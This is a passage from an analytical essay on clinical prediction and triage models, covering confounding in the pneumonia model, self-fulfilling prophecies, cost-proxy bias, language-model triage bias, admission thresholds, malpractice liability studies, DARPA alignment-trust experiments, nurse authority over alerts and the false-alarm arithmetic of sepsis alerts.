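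The new model also learnt the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see it on a graph. They could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions as a whole.

The graphs also exposed patterns that the original project had missed and that an AUC would not have revealed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower patients' risk, and Caruana later said the same about heart disease. This is probably again because these patients reach hospital sooner and get more care. Patients with no blood urea result on record also had a lower risk, perhaps because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. If so, the model had learned from the doctors' own impression of the patient. The heart rate graph had no patients between 40 and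 120 beats a minute because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero.

### The limits of a readable model

A graph shows how a patient characteristic changes the model's prediction, but not why patients with that characteristic lived or died. Caruana and colleagues say plainly that their curves reflect correlations, and that adding or removing one input could change the curves for the others. Their age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and the second might reflect doctors treating the very old differently, but either could be a chance pattern in the data.

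Correcting a curve also requires a number that the records don't contain. In an invented example, an asthmatic patient has a total of −3.0, of which asthma contributes −0.5, and the hospital admits patients with a risk above 10%.

| Asthma term | Total | Risk | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, as learnt | −3.0 | 4.7% | Home |
| 0, deleted | −2.5 | 7.6% | Home |
| +0.5, redrawn | −2.0 | 11.9% | Admit |

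Deleting the asthma term removes the obvious error, but the patient still goes home. Whether +0.5 is the right value is a matter of medical judgement, since all 14,199 patients were in hospital. Caruana warns that taking asthma out of the data and retraining the model would not solve the problem either. For example, wheezing is also among the 46 inputs, and retraining could transfer much of the same misleading reduction in predicted risk to it.

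Doctors are also likely to question only the curves that look wrong. Suppose cancer triples the odds of dying for patients treated at home, but in the hospital's data it multiplies them by only 1.5 because patients with cancer received extra care. The curve would still go up for cancer, as doctors would expect, so probably nobody would correct it, even though it shows only a quarter of the true increase in the odds.

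A readable model can show doctors where to look for confounding, but they need other evidence to measure it or rule it out.

### Harmful predictions that come true

At the invented hospital, the fault would become apparent once asthmatics started dying at home, because the model had predicted that nearly all of them would live. Its AUC would fall from 0.74 to 0.63. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model's AUC can also stay the same or rise while the model harms patients.

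Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital that wants to treat fewer of them builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best outlook. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they get the radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would have helped. With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the result might be:

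| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model appears to have become better at predicting who will live.

The reverse can happen with a good model. If staff treat everyone whom an alert rates as high-risk and save many of them, the alert's AUC falls because those patients survived. A hospital that withdrew the alert for inaccuracy would be making a mistake. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

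| Who got treatment before | Who gets it with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with the best outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients with the best outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The invented pneumonia hospital fits the second row of the table, and the radiotherapy example fits the fourth. The proof covers only the case where a single yes-or-no fact guides treatment and the hospital previously treated all patients alike. Few real hospitals are like that, so the table is more useful as a warning against trusting the AUC than for diagnosing a particular model.

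Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, any change it made to treatment had no effect on the outcome it predicts. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions, but it can still be useful for triage. Sending the 500 mild pneumonia patients home freed 500 beds without changing anyone's risk of death, so the model would have stayed calibrated for them.

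They criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance. They think the best test is a trial that randomly assigns some clinicians to use the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues also said that their pneumonia models would need careful validation, preferably in randomised trials.

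### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model can also accurately predict the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, examined an algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for programmes that give extra support to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of how ill they were. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than their illness warranted.

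Two patients might have the same heart failure and diabetes, but one sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and will cost $7,000. A model that ranks patients by predicted cost could match next year's bills exactly and still put the first patient ahead for extra support, although the second may need it more.

This fault is easier to find than the asthma fault because the evidence is already in the records. Researchers can take patients with the same score and compare how many chronic illnesses they have. If one group is consistently sicker, the score understates its needs, and the developers can train the model to predict illness instead of cost. A doctor who complains that such a model keeps passing over sick patients may be right even if the model predicts costs very well.

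### One detail in the record

Average accuracy can also hide errors that affect only patients whom staff describe in a certain way. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test of this by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, who used emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Each test paired two patients who were about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. Three open-source language models identified that patient well above chance when the records gave only neutral clinical information. The researchers then added details such as a history of psychiatric emergencies and ran the models again. Because nothing else in the records had changed, any harmful switch in priority came from the added details.

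Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the team made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. When the detail described the patient who would deteriorate as a frequent visitor to the emergency department, the models switched to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. With a psychiatric history, they switched in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label did some harm in every model and dataset. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

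The figures of 9.4% and 9.5% are the worst results, and the models varied widely. Even an effect that large would hardly show in an average. If 5% of patients carried the frequent-visitor label, a switch in 9.4% of their comparisons would alter fewer than one in 200 comparisons overall.

Stigmatising phrases did more damage than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Tone may not explain the whole difference, because one pair of phrases described patients in different medical situations. The neutral phrase was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", and the stigmatising one was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Still, injecting drugs can cause serious infections, so the second phrase is hardly a reason to make a patient wait longer.

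Clinicians may not catch this kind of error because they are prone to it themselves. Triage staff also tend to take "frequent flyers" less seriously. If a nurse puts a label like that in the note and the model then rates the patient as able to wait, the model's rating adds no reassurance. The experiment compared pairs of patients outside a live system, so it can't show how often real patients would wait longer. Evidence of that kind is scarce. In the 27 studies that Ashour and El-Banna reviewed, the findings on equity were projections from assumptions, not observations of patients.

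### Evidence that justifies rejecting an accurate model

A hospital has good reason to reject an accurate model if using it would change the care that shaped its training data and nobody has tested how that change would affect patients. The case for rejection is much stronger if doctors can identify a group for whom the model's advice is probably dangerous, as the Pittsburgh researchers could. It is weaker if the only objection is that the model is hard to interpret. A randomised trial showing that fewer patients died when doctors used the network would have outweighed most worries about its 600 weights.

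Such a trial has to be very large or focus on the patients most likely to be harmed. At the invented hospital, deaths rise from 9.7% of patients to 11.5%, and a trial would need about 4,600 patients in each group to detect that reliably. Among asthmatics alone, deaths rise from 2% to 20%, and about 50 in each group would be enough. Researchers can use a readable model's graphs to identify which patients to watch. If the graphs suggest that the advice is dangerous for asthmatics, the researchers should correct the advice before the trial starts.

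One known fault doesn't usually justify rejecting a whole model, because doctors can override the model for the patients affected, as they could have done with the heart score for patients with old bundle branch blocks. With the pneumonia network, the researchers had reason to expect other faults and no good way to look for them. Caruana believes the network had wrongly learnt to treat chest pain and heart disease as signs of lower risk, a fault nobody on the project knew about at the time.

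Rejecting the network may have meant giving up better care. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that for a disease as common as pneumonia, even small improvements in prediction would probably make care significantly better and cheaper. On the smaller dataset, the network was more than a small improvement over logistic regression. On the 14,199 inpatients, its lead was only about 0.02. Some of its accuracy there probably came from patterns like the asthma rule, which helped it predict who had died in hospital but would have misled doctors about who could safely go home.

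## Blame, reputation and disagreement over what to put first

The Pittsburgh researchers rejected the pneumonia network because they distrusted its estimates. But a clinician who fully accepts a model's estimate can still have a sound reason to reject its recommendation. The right threshold for recommending admission depends on how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to admit a well one. Reasonable people disagree about that, and patient records can't resolve the disagreement.

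### Deriving a threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of a heart attack, a missed heart attack has a cost *M*, and a needless admission has a cost *A*. The costs can include anything the decision-maker cares about, such as pain, money or a bed that someone else needed. If the doctor sends the patient home, the average cost is p × M. If the doctor admits the patient, it is (1 − p) × A. Admission is the better choice when

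p × M > (1 − p) × A

Rearranging gives the threshold:

threshold = A / (A + M)

A doctor who thinks a missed case is 99 times as bad as a needless admission should admit anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A doctor who thinks it is 19 times as bad should use a threshold of 5%. The table shows what each would do with a patient whose risk is 3%, counting the harm of a needless admission as 1.

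| Cost of a missed case | Threshold | Average cost of admitting | Average cost of sending home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.97 | 2.97 | Admit |
| 19 | 5% | 0.97 | 0.57 | Send home |

Both doctors accept the 3% estimate. If the hospital's tool uses a 5% threshold, one of them will override it for this patient, and better data on heart attacks would not change that doctor's mind.

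This disagreement can affect many beds. Of the 1,000 imaginary patients in the earlier accuracy example, 600 had a 1% risk, and six of those were urgent. Admitting all 600 would prevent six misses but cause 594 needless admissions, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a needless admission. Someone who considers a miss 19 times as bad would accept at most 114 needless admissions to catch those six patients.

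The formula can also be used to infer the relative harm of the two errors from a threshold. Goldman's chest pain protocol recommended coronary care once the risk of heart attack reached 7%, which implies that missing one is about 13 times as bad as an unnecessary stay. A doctor who considered it 50 times as bad would have a threshold of about 2%, and would override the protocol by sending patients with a risk between 2% and 7% to coronary care, however accurate its estimates were.

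*M* should include only the harm that admission would prevent. Lee and Goldman estimated that sending home a patient with an undiagnosed heart attack at least doubled the risk of death. If so, admission would have prevented at least half of the deaths among those patients. If hospital treatment does little for a condition, missing it does less harm and the threshold should be higher.

### Who bears the cost of each mistake

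A missed case harms the patient most, but the doctor who sent the patient home may also face a complaint, a lawsuit and years of regret. A doctor who orders a needless admission suffers very little from it, even though the patient has an unpleasant night, somebody has to pay for the bed, and another patient may be kept waiting in a corridor.

A doctor and a hospital can therefore use different thresholds even if they agree about what matters to patients. Suppose both put the harm of a miss at 19. Fear of blame adds 20 for the doctor, whose threshold falls to 1/(1 + 39), or 2.5%. The hospital is full, so its manager counts each needless admission as 2, which raises the manager's threshold to 2/(2 + 19), or 9.5%. The doctor would admit the patient with a 3% risk, but the manager would not.

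Lee and Goldman thought fear of legal consequences was one reason chest pain algorithms had so little effect. A computer's advice can add to that fear or relieve it, because it leaves a record that a lawyer can show a jury.

### How jurors judge doctors who defy AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

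Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American juries usually choose between experts hired by each side.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
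|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, Americans rated the doctor 1.22 points higher for giving the dose the AI had advised, whichever dose that was. They rated the doctor 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose rather than the high one, whatever the AI had advised. So agreeing with the AI protected the doctor more than following ordinary practice did. By 2023 the two differences had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29. Agreeing with the AI then gave only about a third as much protection, though Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern held. Changes in the question's wording or in the sample may explain part of the fall.

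German doctors barely distinguished between colleagues who gave the standard dose with the AI's support and those who gave it against the AI's advice. The 0.24-point difference could easily be due to chance. A doctor who overrode a model to give standard care might be better off judged by doctors like these than by a jury.

In triage, the bottom row corresponds to a doctor who sends a patient home against both the model's advice and usual practice. The second row corresponds to a doctor who follows a model's advice to send home a patient whom most colleagues would admit. Americans in 2023 judged doctors who accepted unusual advice about the same as doctors who rejected it, which seems to remove the legal reason for ignoring a model that recommends fewer admissions.

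The model's support for sending a patient home doesn't remove the doctor's legal incentive to admit. The experiments assume that the patient came to harm, but Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely that harm is. Suppose that after a missed heart attack a doctor has a 60% chance of losing a lawsuit, or 40% if the model had also recommended sending the patient home (invented figures). For the patient with a 3% risk, the model's support cuts the doctor's legal risk from 1.8% to 1.2%, but admitting the patient cuts it almost to zero, so a frightened doctor will still admit.

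Studies of radiologists are closer to triage because they involve doctors missing dangerous conditions. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists who had overlooked an abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain. Participants tended to blame the radiologist more if AI had found the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said that a radiologist who missed something AI had caught could be worse off legally than one who missed it without using AI.

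How the radiologist used the AI also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the patient in both versions then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

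The second reading did not help this patient. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, although the researchers did not test why the verdicts differed. A triage nurse could get similar protection by recording an urgency level before seeing the model's.

The same team had found earlier that jurors who learnt how often the AI was wrong blamed radiologists less. That information could matter a great deal in triage. With a 10% threshold, 78% of the flags for the 1,000 imaginary patients were false alarms. A juror told only that the computer flagged a patient who later died will probably think the warning was much clearer than it was.

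Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that this kind of blame discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then go through extra scans and tests, and everyone pays for them. In the formula's terms, the AI's flag makes a miss worse for the doctor but not for the patient.

### Liability law in 2026

Courts have decided too few cases about medical AI to show whether real juries behave this way, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The mock jurors each read a short summary on their own, while real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. Jurors' likely decisions still matter because insurers and lawyers consider them when settling claims, and hospitals consider them when writing policies.

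In both the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that both countries have moved from judging a doctor only by what doctors customarily do towards judging them by what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances. A doctor who overrides a model for a good reason can defend that decision under either test, but needs to have written the reason down.

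In the United States, negligence liability generally stays with the doctor even when AI is involved, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Companies that sell the software have limited exposure, and hospitals may share the liability depending on the facts. The people who choose a model and its threshold are therefore often better protected than the doctor who has to act on its output. Shefali Patil, a management researcher quoted in Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors*, argues that AI is shifting liability onto doctors because they are expected to interpret perfectly what its creators can't fully explain.

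Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became normal. A stronger incentive would help patients whose doctors wrongly distrust a good model, but it would hurt patients like the woman on dialysis in Nevada, who needed someone to ignore the sepsis alert.

### What patients and colleagues think of doctors who use computers

Doctors are rarely sued, but patients and colleagues judge them every day. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, asked people to read short scenarios and rate doctors who did or did not use a computer aid. The participants included students playing patients, 74 real patients in a clinic waiting room and 131 medical students. In every experiment, participants gave the highest rating for diagnostic ability to the doctor who used no aid, including in the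 experiment with medical students, where some of the doctors consulted the aid and then defied it.

Colleagues seem to react the same way to newer tools. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, had 276 clinicians rate a doctor's skill from 1 to 7. The average was 5.93 for a doctor who used no AI, 4.99 for one who used it to check a decision, and 3.79 for one who relied on it as the main tool. The clinicians were rating a stranger described in a few lines of text. People who have worked with a doctor for years have better evidence of that doctor's skill, so the penalty may be smaller in a real department.

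Patients don't object to AI itself. *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, from the University of Michigan, describes a survey in which 3,000 American adults each chose between pairs of imaginary medical visits. As the title indicates, they accepted AI more readily when a clinician was present. Even patients who want a doctor in the room may think less of one who keeps looking at the screen.

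Together, these studies suggest that doctors have an incentive never to open the advice when consulting it is optional. Consulting it can make a doctor look less skilled, and defying it can look negligent if the patient comes to harm. Nobody has shown that doctors reason this way, and the Pittsburgh doctors gave other reasons for not using the heart score.

### Disagreement over which patient comes first

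The threshold formula compares two outcomes for one patient. When beds or medics are scarce, clinicians must choose between patients, and people who agree on every risk may still disagree about whom to treat. For example, a medic might have time either to save two moderately injured soldiers or to treat a third who is closer to death. Someone who wants the most survivors would treat the two, while someone who feels a duty to the person in greatest danger would treat the third.

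In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, investigates whether people are more willing to delegate high-stakes decisions like these to AI that is aligned with them (DARPA, *In the Moment*). DARPA originally planned to show triage professionals decisions made by an aligned algorithm, an ordinary algorithm and a human, without identifying the source of each, and ask which decision-maker they would delegate to (DARPA, 2022).

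Researchers first measure a medic's priorities by asking what the medic would do in invented emergencies. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how the company's system then imitates those priorities. A language model rates how strongly each possible action reflects a given priority, and a simple calculation picks the action whose rating is closest to the medic's own score. To use invented figures, if a medic scores 0.8 for saving the most lives and the two options are rated 0.9 and 0.2, the system chooses the option rated 0.9.

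Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, tested 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics on two priorities, saving the most lives and preserving quality of life. At first, whether a decision-maker shared a participant's priorities did not significantly predict trust for either one. The researchers then simplified the scenarios and added a score showing how badly each casualty was hurt. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for saving lives, but not for quality of life. When they recalculated the alignment scores by a new method, alignment was predictive for both priorities. Because they devised this method after the earlier analysis fell short, the result needs confirmation on new participants.

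In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect among 263 civilians with no medical training. When the AI made the same choices as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Explanations mattered most to people who already agreed with the AI, so the explanations seemed to reinforce trust more than create it.

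The strongest published result comes from the programme's evaluation team. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. When they had to choose, participants preferred the AI aligned with their priorities to an ordinary one 85% of the time. That matches the programme's second-phase target, which Kitware says was raised from 60%. But the correlation between alignment and trust was only 0.22 to 0.23, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. In a forced choice, people can pick the AI they slightly prefer without trusting it very much.

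These experiments may also overstate people's willingness to delegate to a computer. Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether a person or an AI had made the decisions. In a British trial of the same methods in October 2025, participants learnt only after the exercise that the "medic" was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. Dstl had not published the findings as of March 2026. Hiding the AI isolates the effect of shared priorities, but it also removes the algorithm aversion that a real tool would face. Participants also had no real patients at risk and faced no legal liability.

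Another question is whether software should copy a medic's priorities. The programme measures how much medics favour casualties from their own unit and how much they blame the injured for what happened, for instance when choosing between an attacker and a victim. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. An AI that copied a medic's preference for comrades would gain that medic's trust but violate the Convention.

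Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, traces that rule to Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in the French revolutionary army who treated the most dangerously wounded first, regardless of rank. Basu argues that sorting patients is legitimate only insofar as it follows medical need. Civilian triage often departs from medical need too. Basu notes that nurses under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than white patients in the Kaiser Permanente visits that Sax and colleagues studied. Software aligned with those nurses could preserve the difference.

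Some people would prefer an algorithm that does not share their biases. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed people about who should receive a donated kidney. Some suspected that being parents made them favour patients with children, and hoped AI could be more objective. Others wanted AI only to apply rules that human experts had chosen. Either approach would let a hospital set its priorities openly, before any particular patient was waiting. A clinician who disagreed could then challenge the rule instead of overriding it one patient at a time.

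### Nurses who may object but not overrule

A nurse with a good reason to override an alert can do little without the authority to act on it. In Scientific American's fuller account of the sepsis alert in Nevada, the charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Adam Hart to start fluids because of the alert. Hart saw the patient's dialysis catheter and warned that the fluids could harm her. The charge nurse told him to give them anyway, and Hart refused. A doctor happened to overhear the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

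The alert was supposed to support decisions, but the hospital's protocol had turned it into an order, so Hart's clinical judgement looked like disobedience. The hospital would not discuss the case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Kaiser Permanente likewise told the magazine that decisions remain with its care teams. Neither statement settles whose judgement prevails when two members of the team disagree, or whether a nurse who refuses an order risks discipline.

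Nurses' unions want a say before hospitals introduce a tool. At UC Davis Health in California, the union contract let Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, request a formal discussion with managers before they introduced a wearable monitor. Beebe says the managers had few clear answers to the nurses' questions and treated those who asked as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

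The unions are also defending jobs. American Nurse describes a 2024 protest at a Kaiser Permanente hospital against "untested technologies". It also reports that the head of National Nurses United warned the US Senate that health systems were using AI to devalue and automate nursing. The worry about jobs has some basis. IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that one company initially advertised AI assistants at $9 an hour, compared with about $40 for a registered nurse, though it later dropped the comparison. The unions' safety claims may still be true, but their interest in jobs is a reason to check them.

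The European Union's AI Act will give clinicians firmer support. It classifies emergency patient triage systems as high-risk and requires developers to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For AI built into regulated products, which may include some triage software sold as a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus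 for AI approved* says legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements began.

Even then, the Act will not guarantee that the nurse at the bedside can overrule a model. A hospital could give that authority to a doctor or a charge nurse and still comply. In a case like Hart's, the person with the authority to disregard the alert might be the one insisting on the fluids. The nurse who had seen the catheter could then only refuse and hope a doctor would listen.

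## How the way advice is delivered decides whether it is used

A hospital that lets nurses overrule an alert still has to decide when the alert appears, who sees it and who must respond. The table shows what happens to 100 invented patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a hospital with an automatic alert.

| Step | Patients left | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
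| The patient develops sepsis | 100 | |
| The model flags the patient | 80 | Their scores stayed below the threshold |
| The alert comes before treatment has begun | 50 | The doctor had already noticed |
| Someone who can act sees the alert | 40 | It appeared in a chart that nobody had open |
| That person checks the patient | 28 | Staff were busy or tired of false alarms |
| Treatment starts sooner | 20 | The clinician disagreed, or the drug came late |

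If a better model flagged 90 of these patients and nothing else changed, 22 or 23 would get earlier treatment instead of 20. If the hospital kept the old model but staff checked 90% of the alerts they saw, up from 70%, about 26 would.

What staff learn about one alert affects whether they check the next. They can usually recognize a false alarm within hours, but they can easily miss when an alert has helped, because a patient whose infection was caught early may look much like one who was never in danger.

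### A heart score on the ECG printout

ACI-TIPI, a later version of the heart score that the Pittsburgh doctors did not use, needs no form. Staff enter the patient's age and sex and answer two questions about chest pain. The ECG machine analyses the tracing and prints the probability of ischemia at the top of the ECG, which the doctor has to read anyway.

*Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (Selker et al., 1998) tested this with 10,689 patients at ten American emergency departments. The machines printed the score on some patients' ECGs and left it off others. The effect was clearest among unsupervised residents (doctors in training). The table shows where they sent patients who turned out not to have ischemia. Telemetry units monitor the heart but provide less intensive care than coronary care units. The few patients missing from the table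 went to ordinary wards.

| Sent to | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary care | 14% | 10% |
| Telemetry unit | 39% | 31% |
| Home | 45% | 56% |

Across all doctors at hospitals with many coronary care beds and few telemetry beds, the share of these patients sent home rose only from 49% to 52%, which could be due to chance. The score did not make doctors miss more dangerous cases. With or without it, they admitted 96% of patients with heart attacks or unstable angina to a monitored bed, and *Prognostic utility of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* reports that similar numbers died within 30 days.

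It makes sense that unsupervised residents gained most, since they had little experience and nobody to ask. Junior doctors also gained most from the abdominal pain program. But a result from one subgroup is weaker evidence than the same result across the whole trial. Giving doctors advice without waiting for them to ask is also not always enough. Lee and colleagues tried this in 1995 with stickers and flowsheets, and admissions did not change.

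A small change in the printout may have made ACI-TIPI less effective in rural Colorado. In *Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals*, Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues (2006) switched the score on and off in alternate months at ten small hospitals and a clinic. Doctors sent home 53.2% of patients without ischemia when the score was off and 51.2% when it was on. They mistakenly sent home 5.2% of patients with ischemia when it was off and 3.0% when it was on, but those were only seven patients and three patients.

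The newer machines printed two ECG reports, one with the usual interpretation and another with the score. Westfall and colleagues found several cases in which the doctor did not see the report with the score, and heard of others in which staff had bypassed it. Nobody recorded how often this happened. The trial was large enough to detect a change of about 7.5 percentage points among patients without ischemia. Suppose that seeing the score would have led doctors to send home 11 more patients in every 100, as it did with the unsupervised residents. If doctors saw it only half the time, the change would have been 5.5 points, and the trial could easily have missed it.

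The score may also have been less useful to the rural doctors. Their hardest decision was often whether to send a patient to a larger hospital 50 to 180 miles away, which depends only partly on the probability of ischemia.

### A rule that became the standard of care

Researchers at Cook County Hospital in Chicago changed the doctors' routine as well as their paperwork. *Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage of patients* (Reilly et al., 2002) describes their rule for deciding which patients admitted with suspected ischemia needed a monitored bed. The rule used the ECG and three warning signs: low blood pressure, crackling sounds in both lungs, and heart disease already known to be unstable. It sorted patients into four groups by their risk of a major complication within 72 hours.

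*Decision Rule Improves Cardiac Triage* (Hoffman, 2003) describes how a hospital introduced a cardiac triage rule. The team first collected data on how doctors were already triaging patients and simulated what the rule would change. After three months of pilot testing and training, the hospital made the rule its standard of care. A one-page form prompted doctors for the findings they needed and left space to explain any departure from the recommendation. Doctors used the rule for 832 of 1,008 patients, or 83%.

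| | Before the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without major complications who were sent to observation or an unmonitored ward | 42 of 198 (21%) | 350 of 973 (36%) |
| Patients with major complications who were in a cardiac bed | 8 of 9 (89%) | 33 of 35 (94%) |

The first row measures efficiency and the second measures safety. The gain in efficiency is too large to be due to chance, and it came entirely from patients in the lowest risk group. The evidence on safety is much weaker, because only nine patients had complications in the earlier period. The results are compatible with safety having fallen by as much as 11 percentage points.

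More than two years separated the two periods, so some of the 15-point gain may have come from other changes. In the second period, efficiency was 38% when doctors used the rule and 27% when they didn't. The 27% was still higher than in the first period, perhaps because doctors had learnt from the training or because triage was changing anyway. If the patients were otherwise similar, a reasonable guess is that using the rule accounted for about 9 of the 15 points.

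When researchers elsewhere just attached a chest pain rule to the back of a form, doctors reported that it changed one decision in 115 consultations. Cook County's preparation probably explains much of the difference, although the rules and hospitals differed too. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form*, the Cook County researchers returned to the hospital a year after it had stopped recommending the rule. The hospital withdrew its recommendation even though 16 of 19 surveyed doctors thought the rule improved care.

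### Why most alarms are false

Doctors see a heart score only when they are already worried enough to order an ECG. Sepsis alerts can appear for any patient, and most patients don't have sepsis. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 2%, or 20, will develop it. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 16 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 people. Only 16 of its 114 alerts are right:

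share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

= (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 14%

The same model looks far better in a hospital where sepsis is common.

| Patients who develop sepsis | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
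| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

At 2% prevalence, the model would need a specificity of 98.4% for half its alerts to be right. At 90% specificity, a nurse who receives six alerts has about a 40% chance that all six are false. The nurse could reasonably conclude that the model is useless, even though it catches four out of five cases.

### Epic's two sepsis models

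Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so the score could rise because a doctor had already begun to treat an infection. This was a worse problem than low prevalence. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, the model's reported success rate in picking out high-risk patients was 87%. With only the data recorded before clinicians suspected sepsis, the rate was 63%, and with only the data from before they ordered a blood culture, it was 53%.

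Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Ignoring an alert did patients no harm when their doctors were already treating the infection. But doctors who dismiss every alert unread will miss the few that come early enough to help.

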